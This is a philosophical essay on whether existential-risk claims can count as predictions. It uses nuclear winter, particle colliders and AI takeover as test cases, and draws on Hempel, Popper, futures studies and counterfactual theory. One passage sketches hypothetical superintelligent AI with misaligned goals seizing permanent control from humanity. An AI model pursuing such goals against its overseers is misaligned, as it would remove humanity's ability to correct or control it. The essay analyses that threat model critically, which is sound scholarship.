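# Can Claims About Existential Risk Be Predictive When the Catastrophe Has Never Happened?

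## What existential-risk claims say and why they are disputed

An existential risk is a risk that something will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, reserved the term for cases where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. The event itself is an existential catastrophe, and the risk is the chance that it happens. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares rival definitions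 based on premature extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential.

The most important word in these definitions is "permanently", because it excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore leaves out a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, no matter how many cities it destroyed.

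Existential-risk claims meet some of the same suspicion as the much older stories about the end of the world. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), somebody survives in the Mesopotamian flood story and most of its successors, on Earth or in an afterlife, whereas an existential catastrophe is total, irreversible and caused by ordinary natural laws. The idea of such a catastrophe is recent. Most scientists doubted that any species could die out until the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Before the second half of the twentieth century, scientists agreed on no mechanism that could kill off humanity, apart from the eventual running-down of the universe.

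### Sagan's remark and three complaints

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) tried to persuade policymakers that a nuclear war could wreck the climate. He conceded that he met resistance partly because the claim rested on theory. Nobody can check the long-term consequences of nuclear war by experiment, he wrote, "at least not more than once". Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reasonably apply this remark to existential risk in general. Sagan also held that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims. The two remarks are in tension, because the predictions he thought needed the best evidence lack the most direct kind.

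(He had a psychological explanation for the resistance as well, namely denial. That may be true of many people, but the objection about evidence is just as good when someone in denial makes it.)

There are really three complaints behind the joke, and an answer to one of them leaves the others standing.

**There is no past frequency.** Insurers price fire cover by counting past house fires, but no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Pablo and Leo, in *Unprecedented risks*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, call existential risks necessarily unprecedented. Humanity's potential can be permanently destroyed only once, so anyone still facing such a risk lives before it has happened. Bostrom adds that our habits of dealing with danger come from disasters that did recur, such as epidemics, earthquakes and wars, none of which changed the long-term fate of the species. But some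 possible causes of an existential catastrophe, such as asteroid impacts, have occurred many times.

If the catastrophe happens, the claim will have been correct, but there may be no one left to use that knowledge. For this reason, Bostrom rejects trial and error as an approach to existential risk, and Ord calls for foresight instead. Even survivors might be unable to confirm the claim with certainty. In Greaves's example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world with the help of AI. An observer shortly afterwards might find the takeover very likely to be permanent, but could not be certain, because the regime might still fall.

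The complaint is about confirmation, but claims about existential risk can still be refuted. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. People survived to learn that this worry was mistaken, and as Bostrom notes, we now know that such an ignition was physically impossible.

**There is no continuity with observed trends.** Most forecasts that people trust extend a series of measurements a little further. Existential-risk claims usually involve a break in the series, as their proponents acknowledge. Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from impacts from space. Ord dates humanity's power to destroy itself to the last hundred years. A critic can fairly object that a record of survival and growth contains no sign of a sudden drop to zero.

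This objection is stronger for some hazards than for others. Beard and colleagues describe researchers who fit a mathematical curve to the death tolls of past influenza pandemics, or of biological attacks, and use it to estimate the chance of one far larger than any on record. No past pandemic has killed everyone, but the smaller ones provide data to extrapolate from. The estimate assumes that the same curve holds far beyond that data.

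### Three example claims

The following three claims will serve as test cases throughout. They differ a good deal in the kind of support they have.

- **Claim N:** A large nuclear war would put enough soot into the atmosphere to starve most of humanity.
- **Claim C:** A particle collider could create matter that destroys the Earth.
- **Claim A:** AI systems more capable than people, with aims that differ from ours, would permanently take control from humanity.

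Claim N describes a chain of physical and biological steps. Nuclear explosions over cities start huge fires, the fires send up black smoke, and the soot in it absorbs sunlight, which heats the upper air and cools the ground. Sagan and four colleagues calculated the effect for several dozen possible wars. The smallest case he singled out was an attack only on cities, using 0.8 per cent of the explosive yield of the world's strategic weapons.

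In *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, Sagan (1986) describes how cold could lead to hunger. He reported that Canadian wheat and barley survive a drop of two or three degrees Celsius with little harm, but fail completely if the temperature drops one degree more. Farming also needs fuel, fertiliser, pesticides and seed, much of which comes from the countries that would be at war. He cited an international scientific assessment which estimated that the planet could feed about a tenth of its population at the time if every nation had to live on unaided local agriculture. The assessment did not present this as a certain result of war, and the figures date from the 1980s.

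As worded, N falls short of an existential catastrophe, because some people would survive and might rebuild. Concluding that N would lead to one requires a further premise, either that the survivors die out or that they never recover. Sagan was careful to report only that a group of twenty scientists, mainly biologists and ecologists, could not exclude human extinction, which is much weaker than expecting it.

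Claim C comes from speculation in physics. One version involves "strangelets", a hypothetical form of nuclear matter that might absorb the ordinary matter around it if it were stable and negatively charged. Another involves a tiny black hole that sinks to the centre of the Earth and grows there. Bostrom considers both outcomes impossible on our best current theories, but notes that we run accelerator experiments because we don't fully know what will happen. He finds more reassurance in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide with one another at far higher energy densities than the accelerators of 2002 could reach. Similar collisions have therefore happened very often without causing the disaster. He allows, however, that something other than energy density might matter, and that a new machine might produce it for the first time.

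Claim A has no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked. Such a machine would need only a badly chosen goal and enough of an intellectual advantage to pursue it, not hatred of anyone. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord argued that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, decide what becomes of life on Earth because of our intelligence and our ability to communicate and work together. If we build something that surpasses us in those respects, we give up the advantage that put us in charge. This is a reason to worry, but an analogy between species is much looser support than a measurement of how soot absorbs light.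 The other possible source of evidence is the behaviour of existing AI systems.

For asteroid impacts, by contrast, astronomers can estimate the frequency by counting and dating craters and tracking the orbits of bodies still in space. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that an asteroid would probably have to be more than one kilometre across to cause human extinction, and more likely three to ten. He cited an estimate that a body of at least one kilometre strikes about once in half a million years. That gives roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of an impact at the bottom of the dangerous range, and a lower chance of a larger one. This method requires no opinion about human politics or future machines. But no asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, so the step from impact to extinction still rests on a judgement about what people could survive, with the death of the dinosaurs as the nearest precedent.

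### Risk, probability and "if"

The contrast between asteroids and claim A is close to one that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for a chance that people can measure and "uncertainty" for one that they can't. For example, an urn might hold 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are yellow or black in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a red ball is one in three, so a bet on red is a risk in Knight's sense, while a bet on yellow is an uncertainty. The term "existential risk" can confuse newcomers because it covers both. An asteroid impact comes fairly close to Knight's risk, while claim A is a clear case of his uncertainty.

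Whether anyone may put a number on claim A depends on what the number means, and Beard and colleagues distinguish two meanings of probability. On the frequentist view, a probability reflects how often something happens over many observed repetitions. The half-million-year figure for asteroids is of this sort, and claim A has no such probability. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief. One starts with an initial belief, called a prior, and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it as evidence comes in. A person who knows nothing about the sixty balls might start with a probability of one in three for yellow, and raise it if seven of the first ten draws were yellow, with the ball put back each time.

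Most probabilities in the study of existential risk are degrees of belief, including Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Bostrom even counts the first atomic test as an existential risk, although the atmosphere could not have caught fire, because the people deciding whether to run it did not know that. Beard and colleagues answer the objection that a degree of belief is mere opinion by pointing out that anyone who offers one has to give reasons, which others can then attack. That is true, but they also concede that the prior, which hardly matters in most sciences once enough data has accumulated, counts for a great deal where data is scarce. A reviewer of *The Precipice* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarked that a reader with a more sceptical starting point could end up at one in 1,000. Both estimates may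 be sincerely held, but much of the disagreement between them comes from priors held before anyone looked at the evidence.

The last basic notion is the conditional statement, which has the form "if this, then that". The "if" part is the antecedent and the "then" part is the consequent. Claim N can be restated as the conditional "if there is a large nuclear war, then soot will starve most of humanity". A person who is sure that no such war will ever happen can accept N without contradiction. Claim A has the same form, and Ord treats it that way in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. He asks how likely people are to build something more intelligent than humanity this century, then how likely they are to lose control if they do, and multiplies the two probabilities.

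This also affects how past events bear on N. The United States and the Soviet Union set off hundreds of megatons of nuclear explosives in the atmosphere before a treaty ended such tests in 1963, and nobody detected a change in the climate. This seems to count against N, but Sagan answered that the tests were spread over many years, took place above desert scrub, coral atolls and tundra, and set no fires. The antecedent of N requires many cities to burn at nearly the same time. This kind of reply deserves a little suspicion, since a defender of almost any claim can find a missing condition after the fact. It is fair here because soot from fires was the proposed cause of the cold from the start.

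Someone who has to judge N, C, A or another claim like them can work through these questions in order:

1. What kind of statement is it? It may be a prediction that some observation could count against, a scenario that describes only one way things could go, or what the philosopher Karl Popper called prophecy.
2. What exactly is the "if", and what is the "then"?
3. Is the outcome possible, and how does anyone know?
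4. Without a precedent for the whole event, which known causes and past cases bear on its parts?
5. How much comfort can people take from the fact that humanity has survived so far?
6. What probability, or range of probabilities, do models and expert judgement support?
7. If the reasoning is sound, what should people be able to observe before the catastrophe, and what could they still learn if someone prevents it?
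8. Given all of that, how much should the claim count when somebody has to decide what to do?

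## Deciding whether a claim about the future is a prediction

The word "prediction" is more useful if it covers only statements about the future that meet two requirements: stated evidence must imply or support them, and some possible observation must count against them. Everyday usage is broader and can include any statement about the future, such as a horoscope. A scenario doesn't have to meet either requirement, because its author doesn't claim that things will go as described.

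The phrase "imply or support" covers both sides of an old dispute among philosophers of science. Some held that the evidence must logically imply a prediction, while others held that it need only make the prediction more credible. On the stricter view, almost no claim about the effects of a nuclear war is a prediction.

### Laws and starting conditions

The strict view is largely the work of the philosopher Carl Hempel. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, used the example of a metal lid stuck on a glass jar. Someone holds it in warm water and it comes off. The explanation combines general laws (metal expands more than glass when heated, and heat flows from warmer bodies to cooler ones) with facts about the case (the lid is metal, the jar is glass, the water was hot). Together they logically imply that the lid will loosen:

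$$L_1, \ldots, L_r,\; C_1, \ldots, C_k \;\Rightarrow\; E$$

Here the *L*s are laws, the *C*s are particular circumstances and *E* is the event. Philosophers call this the covering-law model, because the event falls under the laws.

The logic is the same whether or not *E* has happened yet. Someone who knew the laws and saw the jar go into the water could have worked out the result beforehand. In 1948 Hempel and Paul Oppenheim therefore held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in what the reasoner already knows. This became known as the symmetry thesis.

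The model is demanding, but it does not require a precedent. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) recounts Evangelista Torricelli's explanation of why a pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet. The weight of the air pushes the water up the pipe, and at 34 feet the column is as heavy as the air can balance. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should hold up a column of mercury a little under two and a half feet high. Torricelli tested this and was right, without needing statistics on past columns of mercury. In the same way, claim N could be a prediction even though no nuclear war has ever caused a global famine, if somebody has the laws and facts needed to derive it.

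Some of what is needed to derive N is known. Physicists know how soot absorbs sunlight. But how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise depend on circumstances nobody can state in advance, such as the targets and the season. No law determines whether countries with spare grain would share it. Facioni (2025), in *What Constitutes a “Good” Prevision?*, points out that social scientists have more or less well-founded theories and models, but nothing comparable to laws. N cannot be derived if even one required law is missing. Hempel added a statistical form of the model, in which a law gives the event a probability instead of certainty, but this form still requires a law.

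Hempel admitted that even astronomers must assume something about the future in order to predict it. To derive where Mars will be next year, they need its present position, the laws of motion, and the premise that nothing, such as a collision with an unexpected comet, will disturb it in the meantime. So even the best predictions in science have an unstated condition that nothing will interfere.

The symmetry thesis came under attack in the late 1950s. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the example of paresis, a brain disease that only syphilis causes. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by an earlier syphilis infection. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so the doctor should predict that any given patient with syphilis will not develop it. Hempel replied that the infection does not explain the paresis by itself, any more than buying a ticket explains winning a sweepstake.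 He continued to hold that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he conceded that the reverse was doubtful. Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* gives the example of a falling barometer, which is a good reason to expect rain but a very poor explanation of it. According to Douglas, most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s.

The paresis example is a useful warning about existential-risk claims. Suppose a nuclear war began because of a false alarm. Any surviving historian would explain the war by the alarm. But there have been several false alarms without a war, so news of another is no reason to expect one. A person can give an excellent account of how a catastrophe would come about and still have poor grounds for expecting it. (Much of the writing on existential risk that people find gripping is of this kind.)

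People can trust a barometer without knowing any meteorology because falling pressure has come before rain many times. No indicator has a comparable record for existential catastrophes, so anyone who predicts such a catastrophe has to rely on knowledge of causes.

### Popper on trends and prophecies

Karl Popper also held that scientists predict by combining laws with particular conditions. He used this view to criticize what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development and that social scientists should use those laws to forecast its course. Marxism was his main target. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that historicists mistake trends for laws.

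A law covers what happens whenever and wherever certain conditions hold, while a trend is only a fact about what has happened somewhere over some period. The world's population has grown for centuries, but no law of nature requires it to keep growing. Popper observed that a trend which has lasted for hundreds or even thousands of years may change within a decade. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it, so anyone who extends one into the future should identify those conditions and give a reason to think they will persist.

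Someone who argues for claim A by extending a curve of rising machine abilities is relying on a trend, and so is a critic who replies that humanity has always survived and grown. Popper's point supports neither argument.

Popper also distinguished prediction from prophecy. Ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. For example, a kettle of water will boil if it gets enough heat. To predict unconditionally that it will boil, one must also know that it will get enough heat. Astronomers can make unconditional predictions of eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is nearly isolated from outside influences, changes little and repeats its motions. Human societies lack these properties, so Popper regarded long-range unconditional forecasts of their history as prophecy, even when they were expressed in scientific terms.

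Claim N is conditional, so it is not prophecy in this sense. The statement that a nuclear war *will* happen and starve most of humanity is much closer to prophecy.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Popper had a further argument, which he thought refuted historicism outright. It runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
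3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no science of historical development comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicists wanted exactly such a science, so their project fails.

Few people would dispute the first premise after antibiotics and nuclear fission, and the argument depends mostly on the second. Popper defended it by arguing that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. Anyone who had predicted the theory of nuclear fission in detail in 1850 would have discovered it then. Popper thought that no predictor, human or machine, could scientifically predict its own future results, because it would obtain them too late for them to count as a prediction.

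This is convincing about the *content* of a discovery. But we may be able to foresee that a discovery will come, or what it would make possible, without knowing what it is. Dmitri Mendeleev could leave gaps in his periodic table for undiscovered elements because he already had the pattern they would fit into. Chemists later filled several of those gaps.

The timing of a breakthrough is harder to predict. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on repairing a flaw in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that same morning he saw how to do it. Nobody was better placed to judge his chances, yet he judged them badly. One surprise does not make all such judgements worthless, since a forecaster who gives each of a hundred breakthroughs a 10 per cent chance should expect about ten of them to happen.

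The first premise also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it. Popper accepted this. He claimed to rule out predictions of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may affect them, and he explicitly said that social scientists could still test their theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

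So the argument does not rule out all forecasts about technology. It is weakest where the relevant knowledge already exists. Claim N concerns weapons that governments already own and smoke that physicists can study now. The claim does not depend on any discovery, though a discovery could still falsify it, such as a cheap way to make food without sunlight.

Other forecasts require only that somebody will make *some* suitable discovery. For example, "Machines will surpass people at most intellectual tasks by 2060" doesn't specify how engineers would build the machines. A forecaster might support it with a trend, which has the weaknesses Popper described, but would not need to know future theories in advance. Such a forecast is much harder to support when more remains unknown. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, the year after the discovery of the neutron,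 but a forecaster in 1833 would have had no basis for predicting one.

Popper's argument is strongest against forecasts that depend on what the discovery turns out to be. Claim A is conditional, so a person can assert it without predicting that anyone will build such systems. But it does predict what the systems would do if built, and that may depend on a design or on methods of control that nobody has thought of yet. Popper's argument is therefore as much a reason to doubt confident reassurance as to doubt confident alarm.

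The physicist David Deutsch takes a stricter view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He notes that in Russian roulette we know the possible outcomes and can work out their probabilities. The future of civilisation depends on knowledge that people have not yet created, so in his view we do not know the possible outcomes, and a figure for our chance of survival is prophecy.

This goes too far, I think most forecasters would answer, because people plainly do have graded expectations about discoveries.

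If people were offered a bet at long odds on a commercial fusion power plant by 2030 and could choose either side, almost all of them would prefer one side and have reasons for it. Deutsch could correctly reply that this reveals only their state of mind, but that is all a degree of belief is meant to describe. Whether careful forecasters do better than guessers is a separate question, which people can check for ordinary technologies.

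### Evidence that falls short of proof

If only derivations from laws counted as predictions, a doctor's prognosis would not be one, and neither would many of an engineer's judgements about a bridge. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, which was first published in 1959 and grew out of work at the research institute RAND, Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960) took this as a reason to change the standard. They counted engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact. They held that explanation and prediction share a logical structure in the exact sciences but not in the inexact ones, which can therefore develop methods designed specifically for prediction. Among these methods, they stressed the systematic use of expert judgement and "pseudo-experiments", such as simulations and games in which people act out a conflict.

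They also accepted generalisations looser than laws. *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, an article on Helmer's contribution to futures studies, calls these "quasi-laws" and attributes to him the view that researchers can use them much as physicists use laws. "Governments at war restrict food exports" might be one. It has exceptions, but a forecaster who ignored it would do worse than one who used it.

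Aligica (2003), in *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies*, applied this approach to futures studies, the academic study of possible futures. He complained that the covering-law model was still damaging the field's authority long after the philosophy behind it had lost its dominance. He argued that predictive arguments are evidential, meaning that their premises give a reason to believe the conclusion but don't guarantee it, as true premises do in a demonstrative argument. Most of the reasoning for N is evidential, as is most of the reasoning that people use to run hospitals and armies.

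Aligica adds that successful prediction takes more than explicit theories and statistics. Forecasters also draw on background knowledge, including local knowledge and tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. This is plausible for an experienced engineer, who has seen many structures stand and some fail. It is less reassuring about existential risk, because nobody has watched a series of existential catastrophes. Firefighters know how cities burn, and farmers know what a late frost does to wheat. Their experience can support individual steps of N, but none of them has seen all the steps happen together.

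The relaxed standard is better because the strict one would disqualify forecasts that people rightly trust. But the relaxed standard needs some limits, since almost anything can count as *some* evidence for a conclusion. A forecaster should at least state the evidence, compare the conclusion with the main alternatives, and say what would change their mind.

### What futures researchers claim to produce

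Facioni traces futures studies to the early Cold War, when people feared a third world war and scientists knew that atomic weapons might cause human extinction. Writers on the field still disagree about whether it makes predictions. Facioni writes that its researchers no longer use the term "prediction", but others still list predictions among the field's products.

The French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel preferred the word "conjecture". In *The Art of Conjecture* (1967), he distinguished *facta*, things that have already happened and that people can verify, from *futura*, things that have not happened yet. Strictly speaking, people can know only *facta*, but for practical purposes they need to know about *futura*. A traveller, for example, wants to know when tonight's plane leaves. De Jouvenel thought a forecaster should offer a reasoned opinion and show how he reached it, so that others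 can dispute it. He also insisted that the future is uncertain and that human action can change it, which is a good reason not to warn of a catastrophe as if it were inevitable.

In *Foundations of Futures Studies* (1997), the sociologist Wendell Bell defended critical realism, the view that the world exists independently of what anyone thinks about it, and that people's knowledge of it is always fallible but can be criticized and tested. On this view, a forecast can be well or badly founded before anyone knows the outcome. Bell called a forecast "presumptively true" if the evidence supports it now, and "terminally true" if the event bears it out. A forecast can be presumptively true but terminally false. For example, if a driver hears that the bridge ahead is down and stops, the forecast "you will go into the river" turns out to be false, even though the evidence supported it when he heard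 the warning.

Clardy (2021), in *What can we know about the future?*, is more sceptical. He takes knowledge to require truth, belief and a rationale, and concludes that the results of futures studies are not knowledge and cannot be. Researchers in the field instead produce five kinds of representation of the future: predictions, projections and forecasts, scenarios, visions, and structures for action. If the only problem is that nobody can check whether a statement is true before the event, the same reasoning would imply that astronomers do not know when the next eclipse is due, which seems implausible. But whether claims about the future count as knowledge matters little here, since a claim can deserve attention without being knowledge.

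Clardy's practical advice is more helpful. He recommends that researchers set out their arguments in the format of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people reason outside formal logic. In that format, an argument for N might look like this:

- **Claim:** A large nuclear war would starve most of humanity.
- **Grounds:** Several countries have enough weapons to set many cities on fire.
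- **Warrant:** Soot high in the atmosphere blocks sunlight, and crops fail in the cold.
- **Backing:** Physicists have measured how soot absorbs light, and agronomists know how much cold crops can stand.
- **Qualifier:** Probably.
- **Rebuttal:** Unless rain washes most of the soot out before it rises high enough.

The qualifier and the rebuttal are what a covering-law derivation lacks. They also show a critic where to begin.

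Tuomi (2019), in *Chronotopes of foresight*, describes a "constructivist" approach that aims to create the future rather than know it. A vision of a world without nuclear weapons is an example. People can reject it as undesirable or impractical, but the continued existence of the weapons does not refute it, because it was not meant to be true.

In *The Greatest Mystery of Futures Studies*, the philosopher Veli Virmajoki (2026) asks what futures studies is about, given that other sciences already study every domain its researchers investigate. Climatologists study the climate, for example, and economists study the economy. He argues that the field has its own object, the "possibility space". This is a structured range of possible futures that crosses several domains, starts from a present whose description people dispute, and changes in response to what people say about it. N fits this description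 rather well, because it involves smoke, crops and grain markets, and because Sagan publicised his calculations in the hope of making the war less likely.

A possibility space contains much more than predictions. *Time and Possibility* (2023), an essay on the time scales that futures researchers use, orders futures from the predictable through the plausible and the possible to the merely conceivable, each range roughly wider than the last. A researcher who places a nuclear famine somewhere in the space has not yet said whether to expect it. Virmajoki, in *The shining*, notes a tension between researchers, who write several scenarios to reflect their uncertainty, and policymakers, who often want a single reliable forecast. A scenario can easily be treated as a prediction when it passes from researchers to policymakers.

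Prestige can also make a forecast seem better supported than it is. Shala (2018) observes in *Foresight and Social Epistemology* that research institutions lend credibility to forecasts, but that their authority is not evidence that the methods are valid. For example, a famous physicist's knowledge of soot gives no extra weight to his opinion about whether governments would share grain.

### Six ways of wording claim N

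People who argue about existential risk often change the wording of a claim without noticing. For example, a speaker defends the claim that a catastrophe could happen, the audience hears that it will happen, and a critic refutes the stronger claim. The table lists six versions of N.

| Wording | What the speaker claims | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Soot from a nuclear war *could* starve most of humanity. | The outcome is possible. | A demonstration that some necessary step cannot happen. |
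| Soot from a nuclear war *will* starve most of humanity. | The war will come, and the famine will follow. | Evidence that a step would fail. Years of peace count only if the speaker sets a date. |
| It *will* do so *unless* governments give up their weapons. | The famine will come if governments keep the weapons. | Governments keep them, and the agreed date passes without a famine. |
| It *would* do so *if* there were a large nuclear war. | Such a war would lead to the famine. The war itself may never come. | A large war without the famine, or evidence that a step would fail. |
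| There is *a 1 per cent chance* of it by 2100. | The speaker has this degree of belief and thinks the evidence supports it. | Flaws in the reasons, or new evidence about the war or the soot. |
| It is *consistent with physics*. | No known physical law rules it out. | A derivation from known laws that it cannot happen. |

"Consistent with physics" is the weakest of these. Everyone on Earth deciding to stop eating next Tuesday is also consistent with physics. The phrase is useful for little except answering someone who thinks the outcome is impossible. "Could" is often just as weak, but some speakers use it to mean that there is positive evidence for a route to the outcome. The listener has to ask which is meant, because "could" may refer either to what our knowledge leaves open or to what is actually possible. Neither wording is a prediction that the famine will happen.

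A claim that a war will cause a catastrophe becomes a testable prediction once it has a date, but the speaker then needs evidence that the war is coming as well as evidence about its effects. In practice, most people who issue such a warning mean that the catastrophe will happen unless somebody acts, and they hope somebody will.

A speaker can keep adding exceptions to a "will unless" claim. Hempel discussed a similar problem with causal statements. Stopping a mammal's heart causes death, but only under normal conditions, which exclude a heart-lung machine. As long as such conditions remain unstated, he wrote, the statement has at best "the character of a promissory note". Lange (2002), a philosopher of science, is less worried by open-ended exceptions. In his example, no one but an aristocrat became an officer in the eighteenth-century British navy unless he had an aristocratic patron, committed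 fraud, showed exceptional gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that". We still understand this generalisation because we can tell which cases would count against it and which would be excused as exceptions.

The same test works for N. If the speaker says "unless governments give up their weapons, or something like that", they can fairly cite a treaty that effectively protects cities from attack as the reason no famine occurred. But if cities burn and there is no famine because rain washes out the soot, the speaker was wrong. "Unless something prevents it" would excuse any failure, so no outcome could count against the claim.

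N was originally stated in the "would if" form. This form is the easiest to investigate in peacetime, since researchers can study fires, smoke and crops without knowing whether a war is coming. It is the kind of conditional prediction Popper approved of, but it does not by itself imply that a famine is likely.

If the famine didn't happen, we would learn little about whether the version with a number was right, even though that version looks the most precise. Suppose one forecaster gives the famine a 1 per cent chance by 2100, another gives it 0.1 per cent, and we initially think each figure equally likely to be right. The first forecaster has then given a probability of 0.99 to there being no famine, and the second 0.999. If 2100 arrives without one, by Bayes' theorem our confidence in the first figure should fall from 50 per cent to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.999), or about 49.8 per cent. If the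 famine did happen, it should rise to about 91 per cent.

The 1 per cent still has meaning as a degree of belief, which is how the mathematician Bruno de Finetti understood every probability, according to Facioni. A reader can criticise the forecast by asking how likely the forecaster thinks a large war is, how much soot he expects it to produce, and why.

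## Stating the claim as a conditional

In its "would if" form, claim N is a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen, or would have happened, if some condition were or had been different. "She would have caught the train if she had left earlier" is another counterfactual. People judge it easily because they make the same background assumptions without stating them, for instance that the train would still have left on time. With N and A, they may make different assumptions and argue for a long time before they notice.

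It helps to write down four things:

1. the antecedent, precisely enough that people could tell whether it had come about
2. what stays as it actually is
3. the steps from the antecedent to the consequent
4. what would have to be different for the consequent not to follow

Antecedents are often vaguer than they look. *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2024) discusses Arthur Eddington, the Quaker astronomer who observed in 1919 that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Eddington took up Einstein's theory partly because he hoped to reconcile British and German scientists after the war. "If Eddington had not been a Quaker" could mean that he held other religious beliefs or that he had lost his faith in humanity, and the two lead to very different outcomes. "A large nuclear war" is vague in the same way. It could mean missiles striking silos in empty country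 or the burning of several hundred cities, and the mechanism behind N requires burning cities.

### Lewis's closest worlds

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of what makes a counterfactual true. His account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. "If A were true, C would be true" holds when some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. His example was "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". In some possible worlds, tailless kangaroos stay upright on crutches, but those worlds are too far from ours to make the conditional false.

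"Closer" can't mean "more alike overall", as the philosopher Kit Fine showed in 1975. Most people would accept that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a wire fails, so that no war follows, is much more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war. If closeness were overall likeness, we would have to conclude that the wire would have failed and there would have been no war.

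Lewis replied in 1979 with a more careful ranking of which worlds are closest to ours. Avoiding large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching our history exactly for as long as possible, and then by avoiding small breaches. Approximate likeness counts for little or nothing. So the closest world where Nixon presses the button is the same as ours until just beforehand, when a "small miracle" (a few neurons firing differently) makes him press it. After that, events follow the laws of nature. A second small miracle in the wire would stop the war, but it would not restore an exact match with our history, because Nixon would remember what he did and his fingerprint would be on the button. Removing every trace would take an enormous miracle.

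The catastrophes in N and A would be very different from anything people are used to, but that is no reason to think they would not follow from their antecedents. Anyone who expects the wire to fail or the soot to wash out has to identify a cause.

Lewis doesn't provide a way to find out which counterfactuals are true. Virmajoki complains that on Lewis's account the scenario simply develops according to the laws of nature once the antecedent has changed, which is little help to a historian or to anyone assessing N.

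### Woodward's interventions

The philosopher James Woodward offered a more practical account in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Take the sentence "If the barometer reading had dropped, there would have been a storm". A storm is likely if the reading drops because the air pressure drops, but not if somebody pushes the needle down with a finger. Woodward thought we should consider the second case when we want to know whether the barometer affects the weather.

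He called such a change an intervention. Roughly, an intervention on X changes X without affecting the outcome Y by any other route, and it is unrelated to Y's other causes. The pressure drop is not an intervention on the needle, because it moves the needle but also causes the storm directly.

On this view, people can stipulate the antecedent without saying how it would have come about or whether it was likely. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (2020), Virmajoki asks whether he would have eaten bread for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal, which is what he actually ate, in the kitchen. If the oatmeal was missing because he hadn't been to the shop, there would probably have been no bread either, but if his children had eaten all the oatmeal, there would still have been bread. But if the question is what difference the oatmeal makes, we should remove only the oatmeal and leave the bread.

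The same confusion arises with N. A critic may say that a nuclear war would follow a long crisis, during which governments would stockpile grain, so fewer people would starve. That may be true, but it answers a different question. The grain would save people because of the crisis, and the critic has said nothing about what soot does to harvests. (The critic's question still matters to anyone planning for an actual war, which will have to start somehow.)

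Applying Woodward's account requires causal knowledge in two places. We must already know that fingers do not cause storms to recognise the finger as an intervention, and we need generalisations about how one thing leads to another to work out what follows from a change. Woodward accepted that he was therefore not explaining causation in terms of something simpler. This circularity is less of a problem than it sounds, because we need to know about causal links other than the one in question. For example, a researcher can work out whether a nuclear war would cause a famine from what is already known about smoke and wheat.

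Where that knowledge comes from is a question for history and science, and a general pattern may not settle a particular case. *Counterfactual histories and possible futures* (2020), also by Virmajoki, gives the example of Galileo's trial, which people often take as a simple case of an authority censoring an awkward idea, although personal quarrels and weaknesses in his arguments also played a part.

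*Counterfactual spaces* (2026) points out that people often reason about counterfactuals in which nobody intervenes. For example, someone reconstructing the weather could reasonably say, "If the barometer had been lower this morning, the pressure would have been lower too." This doesn't imply that tampering with the barometer would have changed the pressure.

### What stays fixed

Suppose a footballer kicks a ball and it rolls away. A teammate was standing behind her, ready to kick it if she missed. Her kick made the ball roll, though it would have rolled even if she hadn't kicked it.

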